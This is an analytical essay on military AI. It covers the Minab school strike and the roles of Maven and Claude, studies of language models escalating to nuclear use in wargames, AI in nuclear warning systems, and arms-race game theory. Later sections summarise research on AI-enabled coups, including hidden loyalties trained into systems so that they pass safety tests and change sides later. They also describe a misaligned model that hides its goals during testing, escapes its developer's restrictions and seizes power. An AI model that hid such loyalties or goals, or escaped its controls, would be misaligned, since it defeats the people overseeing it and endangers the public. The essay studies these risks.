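The agency keeps its records of possible targets in MIDB, a database from the 1980s that relies heavily on manual updates. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site had changed and recorded this in another digital tool, but that tool wasn't linked to MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry.

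Officers also had general warnings that their information was old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report based on three sources, who said that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts to recheck outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also used target vetting, an optional check of the accuracy of the intelligence behind each target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this check on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

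Most of the Pentagon staff whose job was to protect civilians had gone by the time of the strike. The Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm once had about 200 staff, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, and its teams helped commanders make sure that targets were military (Michigan Public, 2026). Hegseth cut the teams by about 90%, and the one at Central Command shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from that team checked the Minab site before the strike, according to Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a summary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus of Bloomberg's September investigation.

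A larger team might still have missed the school. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. But he said people there already knew the list was out of date. The building had been a school for about a decade, most of it before the cuts.

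The wrong entry in the database is the one failure without which the attack could hardly have happened. People made that error years before Claude existed, and later failures removed chances to catch it.

### What Maven and Claude did

By the time of the strike, the Maven Smart System combined data from more than 150 sources. While the Americans were planning the war, it suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's sources. It also helped to assess strikes afterwards. Palantir had built Claude into the American version of Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude hours before the war began.

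The Decoder writes that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Other reports give a similar figure, more than 1,000, for the targets that American forces struck in the first 24 hours. It is unlikely that a language model found 1,000 new targets in a day and that officers approved practically all of them. The software more probably sorted, ranked and matched records that people already had, since the Americans and Israelis had spent "thousands of hours" choosing sites before the war, and many of the locations came from Israeli intelligence.

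The pace of the campaign fits this explanation. The 13,000 targets struck in 38 days average about 340 a day. The first day was about three times as busy, as one would expect if planners had saved up a list for it. The later decline may have had other causes, such as a shortage of missiles or of worthwhile targets.

There is much less evidence about the strike on the school itself. The Washington Post says Maven gave coordinates for the campaign in general. Just Security, citing press reports, says officers at Central Command created the coordinates for this strike from the Defense Intelligence Agency's data. Both could be true if the officers worked in Maven, but nobody has shown that they did. A former senior defence official warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved, and said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

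No public account shows that Claude processed the record for Minab. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, reports that, contrary to many early stories, a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive role in choosing the targets. Claude could have summarised the file on the base or not processed it at all. The Pentagon says Grok also contributed to work in Maven, so it is also unclear which model did which work.

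Anthropic has not clarified what part AI played in the strike. In its March lawsuit against the government, it cited press reports that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's tools to help attack Iran. It declined to comment for the Washington Post's article on the school. Anthropic's two red lines would not have prevented the strike, because officers approved the targets and the strike did not involve surveillance of Americans.

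Maven's poor object recognition, especially in bad weather, probably played no part in the strike, though Air Force Times connects the two. The sky over Minab was clear, and no account suggests that the software mistook the school for a naval base. The military had labelled the building as one long before.

### From old data to overreliance on AI

In March, officials mostly blamed old data. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency's label. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relays that AI was an "unlikely" cause. A week later, Albergotti (2026) gave a similar account in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, citing former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

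In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that overreliance on AI was also a cause, citing Pentagon officials with direct knowledge of the internal inquiry. The officials still blamed the old intelligence and the staff cuts, but said some people at Central Command had expected Maven to notice outdated or contradictory information by itself. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) adds from the same report that Maven helped staff do in minutes what had once taken hours. Its headline goes too far, because the Pentagon itself declined to comment and the officials named AI as one cause among several.

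The two accounts are compatible. In March the officials addressed whether software had mistaken a school for a military building, which it probably had not. By September they were describing people who left part of the checking to the software. This is a form of automation bias in which people miss a danger because the system doesn't warn them.

CNN's report makes this harder to interpret, because its sources say there were alerts. The alerts may have been in another program, or they may have shown only that a record was old, not that anything contradicted it. If thousands of records were equally old, officers in a hurry could easily have dismissed such an alert. In that case, some officers relied on the software too much and others too little, since an officer who took the alert seriously would have looked at a newer picture.

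Everyone who has spoken about the strike has an interest in where the blame falls. Blaming old data protects Maven, which the Pentagon was expanding, while blaming Maven takes some of the pressure off the officers who approved the target. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. According to Erfan, Palantir has since given Maven the ability to recheck intelligence and flag errors that people missed. This suggests that Palantir could have built the check earlier if the Pentagon had asked for it, though adding it after the strike is not an admission of fault.

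The check could have been simple. The school had had an online presence for years, and some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. More AI of this kind might have saved the children in Minab. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, nevertheless holds the command responsible and said there was no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

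### The UN finding and the unpublished inquiry

In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had carried out the strike and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Lotz reports that the mission concluded the United States had failed to "do everything feasible to verify that it was a military objective". The investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). They reached the same conclusion about a strike on a sports centre, which Central Command denies carrying out.

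The mission's finding on verification is much easier to accept than its finding of a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Amnesty International had both concluded in March that American forces failed to take all feasible precautions. The school was a fixed building, the Americans had years to examine it, and the evidence was in public satellite images.

A war crime usually also requires a guilty state of mind. Just Security argued in March that the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake based on an old database would not qualify. It described a court-martial for dereliction of duty as more realistic, because negligence would be enough. Just Security mainly examined the crime of intentionally attacking civilian objects. The UN mission named a different crime, and its standard of "reasonable grounds"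 is lower than the one a criminal court would apply.

The ignored warnings that CNN reported in July make the case against the commanders stronger than it looked in March. But the warnings were that thousands of records were old, not that one of them described a school. Software could also affect the legal question, because what is "feasible" depends partly on the time and resources available. An army with a tool that can check a site in seconds has less excuse for not checking it.

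The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for the results to be published. Hegseth had said they would be published "when the appropriate time is right". After the 2021 Kabul drone strike, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

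The Minab report was still unpublished in late September 2026, although officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months. The full report may not explain the error properly. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) found in July that military leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally accompanies such an inquiry.

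### Would the same strike have happened at human speed?

If the Americans had gone to war with the same database and the same small civilian-protection staff, but without Maven or Claude, the building would very probably still have been on a list of possible targets. The United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, and the building had been mislabeled for years.

It is less clear that American planners would have hit the school that morning if they could have processed only a tenth as many targets. They would have struck about 100 on the first day, and a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might well have been among them. But Amnesty found that the attack struck 12 other structures in the compound as well as the school, and planners limited to fewer targets might have left the school, a supposed factory at the compound's edge, until later. A delay of even a day could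 have saved almost everyone, because Iran had just closed its schools.

Reviewers working more slowly would also have had a better chance of noticing the sports field, but only if they had a recent picture. Staff had already reviewed the building several times without correcting the database. In 1999, without machine learning to speed up their work, American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

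Without AI, the same massacre would have happened only if the building was on the list, it was hit before the children left, and slower reviewers missed the error. If the chances of these steps are 90%, 50% and 70%, the chance of all three is about 32%. With more pessimistic guesses of 95%, 80% and 90%, it is about 68%. Nobody knows the right numbers, but even someone who thinks each step is likely should have some doubt that the same children would have died without AI.

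AI may well have contributed to the deaths in Minab, mainly by speeding up the campaign and giving some officers false confidence that the software would catch old data. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about Lavender, whose users have described how they relied on it. The public still doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether Claude handled its file, or how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike.

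## Could military AI cause harm on the scale of a catastrophe?

A catastrophe would kill many times more people than the Minab strike did. A dictatorship that nobody can remove might do as much damage while killing fewer people. Military AI could push a crisis towards nuclear war, mislead the people who watch for incoming missiles, or give a few leaders forces that never refuse an order.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

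A language model could help start a nuclear war without controlling any weapons. Suppose two nuclear powers are fighting over an island. Staff on one side ask a model for options, and its list includes a nuclear threat that human planners would have left out. Their sleep-deprived leader chooses the threat. The other side's staff ask their own model how to respond, and it recommends a bigger threat. People approve every step, but both sides end up closer to nuclear war than they would have been without the models' advice.

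Researchers have tested how models behave in such a crisis by having them play the leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, one model ran eight invented nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack. In the scenario that began peacefully, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions, but it took so many actions that it averaged more than one nuclear attack per simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time.

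Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more elaborate contest with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, which could destroy the enemy's homeland. When one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

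GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may therefore behave differently when it is about to lose.

Three of Payne's games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose this in only one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 picked a less extreme action and the game's accident rule escalated it to all-out war. The rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, and it never moved an action down. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the published totals include the escalated moves as if the models had chosen them.

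### Why the games may not predict a real crisis

Payne's rules also rewarded aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won. Both sides lost some of their forces in nuclear combat, but a player who wanted to win still had good reasons to escalate.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, got a very different result when they left the models' goals open. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes their simulated border dispute, in which the models could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The models avoided war, and avoided it again when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each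 version just a few times, so they don't claim to know whether the goal or the free choice of moves made the difference.

The largest later experiment found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios, with different countries and wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, making up 8% to 22% of each model's answers.

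The 95% and 2% figures differ partly because the first counts games and the second counts individual decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns for two players, or 31 decisions. If a model chose nuclear use 1.9% of the time, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found, it would do so at least once in about 45% of games that long, assuming the decisions are independent. A model that rarely recommends a nuclear strike is therefore much more likely to recommend one at some point in a crisis if leaders ask it for advice dozens of times.

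Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the crisis scenarios, all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The two countries have different nuclear policies, so this difference isn't necessarily bias.

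Shifts in a model's willingness to strike are harder to defend when nothing relevant has changed. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. In an informal test described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to launch a conventional strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians to save 1,000 of its own. The model chose to strike in 10 of 12 runs when it played the United States against China, but never when the countries were swapped and the text was otherwise the same. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern.

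Models may also have learned a distorted picture of nuclear strategy. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that the classic books on the subject are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials' private doubts rarely reach the training data. Panda and Reddie conclude that we can learn a lot about models from games between them, but little about how people would fight.

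None of these experiments included a leader who could ignore the advice, or tested whether the advice would change a real leader's mind, so they are poor evidence of how likely a war is. They do provide much stronger evidence that a model's advice can depend on a deadline, a stated goal or chance, which is a serious fault in an adviser even if its average answer is moderate.

### Nuclear warning and the minutes to decide

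In a nuclear warning system, satellites look for the heat of a launch, radars later pick up the missiles, and officers judge whether an attack is real before a leader decides how to respond. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American systems already detect and track launches semi-automatically, and that the United States is modernising them. AI could sort and check the incoming data and present it to the people in charge.

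The Soviet Union came close to disaster with a much simpler system. In September 1983 its satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. Better software might have recognised the sunlight, but it might also have reported the launch with a confidence score of 99%, which would have made the report harder to reject.

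Real attacks are so rare that even an accurate warning system would give mostly false alarms. Suppose a system examines 1,000 odd signals a year and wrongly classifies one of them as an attack. If the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real attack. A system with a tenth as many errors would still give about 100. Yet its operators might trust it more because its alarms were so rare.

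Nobody has data from a nuclear war to train such a system on. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle. An enemy who disperses bombers and moves missiles during a crisis may only be protecting them, but software trained on peacetime data could classify this as preparation for an attack.

How much of this people can correct depends on how much time they have. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking a warning and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. It argues that hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre around sensors, can cut this to less than ten. If a second radar needs ten minutes to confirm an attack, a leader with only eight can't wait for it. The article attributes the gliders to AI-enabled guidance, but Russia put its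 Avangard glider into service in 2019, well before today's language models, so AI is at most part of the cause. AI could also recover some of the lost time by checking data faster.

The extra minutes would do little good if the leader spent them reading unreliable summaries. Slovic and Lin warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026) that AI could overwhelm decision-makers with information and amplify their existing blind spots. Leaders may also see false information from outside the warning system. According to AI Frontiers, American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images online and helped spread them.

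### Armed forces that obey one person

A coup needs thousands of people to go along with it. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation, even in an established democracy.

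Davidson and colleagues describe how a leader could first replace soldiers, analysts and civil servants with AI systems that obey only that leader. Surveillance software could then find opponents before they organised. If the leader ignored a court or cancelled an election, few people would be left who could refuse to cooperate. Alternatively, the head of an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into military robots, which would pass their safety tests and change sides later. Davidson and colleagues also worry that a few officials could keep the best systems for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks to themselves.

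A plot is more likely to stay secret when it needs fewer people. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 37%. If machines do most of the work and only ten people are needed, that chance rises to about 99%.

Fully automated forces do not exist yet. Ukraine's self-guiding drones still depend on people to launch, load and repair them, and those people could refuse. Automated mass surveillance is much more advanced. The East German secret police needed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, whereas Israel reportedly uses an AI system called Lavender to rate most of Gaza's residents. A government could use similar tools to stay in power long before it had robots that could help it seize power.

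Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Having several suppliers gives some protection against one company with a secret plan, but none against a president whom all the models obey. Models that refused illegal orders would help in that case, but whoever decided what they refused would also gain power.

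### Would commanders give up that much control?

Sceptics answer that commanders value reliability and dislike giving up control. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the US Air Force will need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with AI agents. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to let a machine make the most important decision of their lives. Most nuclear targets are also large and chosen in advance, so armies need AI much less for them than for finding a hidden missile launcher. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 published Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Published requests might leave out secret projects, but seven of the nine nuclear powers have also said that people will stay in control.

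This is a strong argument against the fear that a government will let AI launch nuclear weapons. It is weaker when AI only gives advice, because people can come to depend on software without deciding to, as some officers reportedly did with Maven before the Minab strike. Futurism, relaying a Politico report, quotes an expert who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on AI in nuclear command. The article also mentions commanders who would like a system that draws on war game results during a crisis.

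A leader's desire for control increases the danger of a coup, because a leader who wants complete obedience might replace soldiers with machines. AI Frontiers presents the same desire as a reason not to fear autonomous launches, observing that China's leaders want machines that follow orders from the top.

### Are armies the likeliest place for a first catastrophe?

Criminals could use AI to attack hospitals, water supplies or power grids. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* expects other companies' models, and eventually freely available ones, to gain offensive cyber skills like those of Anthropic's Mythos, so that small groups could disrupt infrastructure with less expertise. Killing many thousands of people this way would still be difficult. When a winter storm blacked out much of Texas in 2021, the state counted 246 deaths, so an attack would probably have to last longer or cover a much larger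 area. Russian military intelligence, rather than criminals, carried out the most expensive cyberattack so far, NotPetya in 2017.

Engineered pathogens are more dangerous because they can spread by themselves. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody, largely because it had used a harmless vaccine strain. Good advice from an AI could have corrected that mistake, but the cult would still have had to obtain a deadly strain, grow it and spread it effectively, and advice solves only part of that. Governments have more of the necessary staff and equipment, so a catastrophe of this kind may also come from military use of AI.

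An AI company could also lose control of a model it uses for its own research. The model would have to acquire goals its developers did not intend, hide them during testing, escape the company's restrictions and then gain enough influence to do harm. Access to weapons would make the last step much easier. One participant in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because few people would be left to restrain it.

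Armies already own weapons that can kill thousands, use them deliberately, and are adopting AI to help choose targets. A criminal group or a runaway model would first have to acquire comparable means, so armies are better placed to cause a first catastrophe.

Military AI is probably most likely to cause a catastrophe by letting armies strike many more targets in a conventional war, rather than through a nuclear launch or a coup. The hypothetical army that used AI to process 500 candidate targets a day killed 55 more people a day by mistake than it had before. At that rate, the extra deaths would reach 10,000 in about six months. Something like this may already have happened in Gaza.

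This makes armies the best guess for the source of the first AI catastrophe, though not overwhelmingly likely. Very few governments can fight a war on that scale, while the number of people able to misuse a powerful civilian model could grow quickly. The worst catastrophe may also come from a source other than armies, because an epidemic can keep spreading, whereas an air campaign ends when the bombing stops.

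## Will the major powers develop military AI regardless?

Few armies would give up software that lets them strike ten times as many targets if they expected the enemy to use it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps show when this expectation pushes both sides to build such software.

### Two countries, each deciding whether to build

Suppose two equally strong countries are each deciding whether to build a new military AI system. If neither builds it, both score 0. Building lowers a country's score by 3, which accounts for money and the risk of accidents. A country that builds alone gains an advantage worth 5, so it scores 2, while the other scores −6. If both build, the advantages cancel out and each scores −3. The table shows one country's score in this case and in a second case where building alone brings an advantage of only 2.

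| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −6 |
| Build (advantage of 5) | 2 | −3 |
| Build (advantage of 2) | −1 | −3 |

When the advantage is 5, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. If the rival doesn't build, building scores 2 instead of 0, and if the rival does, it scores −3 instead of −6. Both countries therefore build and score −3, though each would have scored 0 if neither had built. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call military AI inevitable usually have something like it in mind.

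When the advantage is only 2, mutual restraint is stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual building is also stable, because neither side wants to be the only one without the system. With these numbers, a country can expect to do better by restraining only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to restrain too.

Building military AI is a country's best choice regardless of what its rival does only if the downside of building is smaller than both the advantage of being the only one to build and the loss from being left behind. If the downside is larger than both, the country should hold back even when its rival builds.

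Some governments may not want mutual restraint. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that President Trump wants the United States to win a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". A government that expects to win may prefer racing to making an agreement, even if both sides would keep it.

### How verification and a first-mover advantage change the result

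Now suppose that each country has an 80% chance of discovering a secret programme early enough to build its own system in time. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country that cheats still loses 3 points every time but gains the 5-point advantage only one time in five, so it averages −2. Keeping the agreement scores 0, so mutual restraint becomes stable even though the weapon is as useful as before. Restraint also requires much less trust, since it is now the better choice if the rival is more than about 23% likely to restrain itself.

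A larger first-mover advantage makes cheating more tempting. To deter it, the chance of discovery has to exceed 1 minus the cost divided by the advantage. With a cost of 3, that is 40% for an advantage of 5 and 90% for an advantage of 30. If the first country to get the system could disarm its rival in a day, discovery would probably come too late to help. A country has much less reason to cheat if others can copy the system within months.

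Limits on military AI are unusually hard to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone that waits for a pilot's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval step with a software update.

Countries also choose how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build a very powerful AI, where each team can move faster by giving up some safety. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The enmity e ranges from 0, when a team considers a rival's safe victory as good as its own, to 1, when it considers that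 victory as bad as a disaster.

With μ at 1, two completely hostile teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. But if two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take full precautions. Better relations could therefore reduce the danger even if nobody agrees to stop building.

In the model, teams take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which complicates verification. Inspectors may slow a race by confirming that a rival is keeping a promise, but may speed it up if they also report that the rival is only a month behind. However, the model fits targeting software poorly because it assumes that the winner takes everything, and such software is still useful to the army that gets it second.

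### Why defensive weapons can start a race

Countries that only want to be safe can still end up in an arms race, because the weapons that protect one country may frighten its neighbour. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he argued that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

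Some military AI is easier to classify as defensive or offensive than other kinds. The Phalanx gun defends the ship it is mounted on and doesn't threaten anyone a hundred kilometres away. Target-finding software is much harder to classify, because it can find an invader's tanks or the air defences of a neighbour that its user plans to attack. A general-purpose model is harder still, since an army can also use it for administrative work such as payroll.

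It is also unclear whether AI favours attack or defence. Small drones have made it very dangerous for either army in Ukraine to advance, which mostly helps the defender, but software that prepares 1,000 targets for the first day of a war helps whoever strikes first. By Jervis's reasoning, such software should worry rivals more than the drones do, even though no machine chooses a target by itself.

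### What the United States, China and Russia are building

Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 set up seven "pace-setting projects". One, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, is developing AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Under the strategy, the newest commercial models should also be in use within 30 days of public release. For the 2026 budget year the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, the first time they had their own section of the budget. About $9.4 billion of this was for flying drones. The total was less than 2% of a defence request of about $1 trillion, though other programmes also fund AI.

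China publishes no comparable figure, but in his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 Chinese contract awards from 2023 and 2024 that involved AI, and found that the winners included many newer private companies, as well as state-owned arms makers and universities. The centre also studied the Chinese military's requests for AI projects, and found many for drone swarms and software to support commanders' decisions.

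Much of this work uses open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms forbade military use, but it had no practical way to enforce them. By 2025 Chinese developers offered strong models of their own. Reuters found about a dozen army tenders mentioning DeepSeek that year, and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. The state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, though this does not show that the system's judgement was good.

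Once an army has copied an open-weight model, the supplier cannot withdraw it, and inspectors cannot find out from the supplier how the army is using it. Even if American developers refused all military work, China's army would still have capable models.

However, Chinese defence experts also have doubts about military AI. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at the same Georgetown centre, reviewed 59 of their articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). Many of the experts worried about poor data, unreliable systems and the risk that AI could escalate a crisis. These concerns give China reasons to move slowly whether or not America shows restraint.

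Russia has the most immediate reason to build military AI, because it is fighting an enemy that also uses self-guiding drones. In 2025 it created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems. Ukraine's military intelligence says one Russian drone, the V2U, can search for and select targets by itself, using an American Nvidia computer on a Chinese circuit board. Russia's programme therefore depends on foreign electronics, and restricting their supply would be more likely to slow it than to stop it.

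All three countries are building decision-support systems and more autonomous drones. Their spending shows that they will build while their rivals do. Both versions of the game predict this, so the spending can't show what they would do if the others stopped.

### Weapons that governments agreed to give up

Major powers have sometimes given up weapons that their rivals kept. On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for the Soviet Union. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable, and thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. American research might also have shown poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. In the terms of the game, the harm from building was greater than either the advantage or the loss from being left behind.

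The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons for every country that joined, but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the cause until 1992. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

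The Soviet Union built biological weapons even though the United States had stopped. American restraint lasted because it had never depended on Soviet honesty. It would have been much harder to sustain if biological weapons had been as useful in battle as drones are now.

Chemical weapons took longer to ban, but governments could check the ban much better. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use, but many countries kept stocks so that they could retaliate. Fear of retaliation was probably one reason Germany and Britain did not gas each other's troops in the Second World War. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 added inspections, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes they had declared. However, Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and Britain blames Russia for an attack with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in 2018.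 Inspectors can confirm the destruction of thousands of tonnes more easily than they can find a few hidden kilograms, and software is even easier to hide.

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for banning an autonomous weapon before it spreads. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, agreed to it in 1995. A Chinese company had been advertising a blinding laser, and the United States had several laser weapons in development. The ban has held, but it required armies to give up little. It covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies could keep using lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle people.

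The same forum failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, so Canada and other supporters of a ban negotiated a treaty outside it, which countries signed in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 countries did. The trade in mines nearly ended, and the United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. Then Russia laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, all of which border Russia, announced they were leaving the treaty.

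The landmine treaty influenced even countries that never signed it, but some of Russia's neighbours withdrew because they saw Russia as a threat and it had kept the weapon. An agreement on autonomous weapons that Russia didn't join could face the same problem there.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (*On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

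This promise resembles Nixon's decision more than the chemical weapons treaty. Neither government can easily check the other's software, but neither leader has much to gain by letting a machine decide. The promise is also narrow, because it leaves both countries free to use AI to interpret warning data or to advise the person who decides.

A year later, the nuclear powers would not support even a non-binding United Nations (UN) resolution on the subject. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to call on them to ensure that people keep ultimate control over nuclear weapons. The United States voted no. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every other nuclear-armed state also voted no or abstained.

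The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. The resolution passed by 166 to 5. Klare reports that the US delegation objected to "creating a global governance regime". This is an objection to any central control over the technology, so a Chinese promise of restraint would not resolve it.

### The summit in Spain and the failure in Geneva

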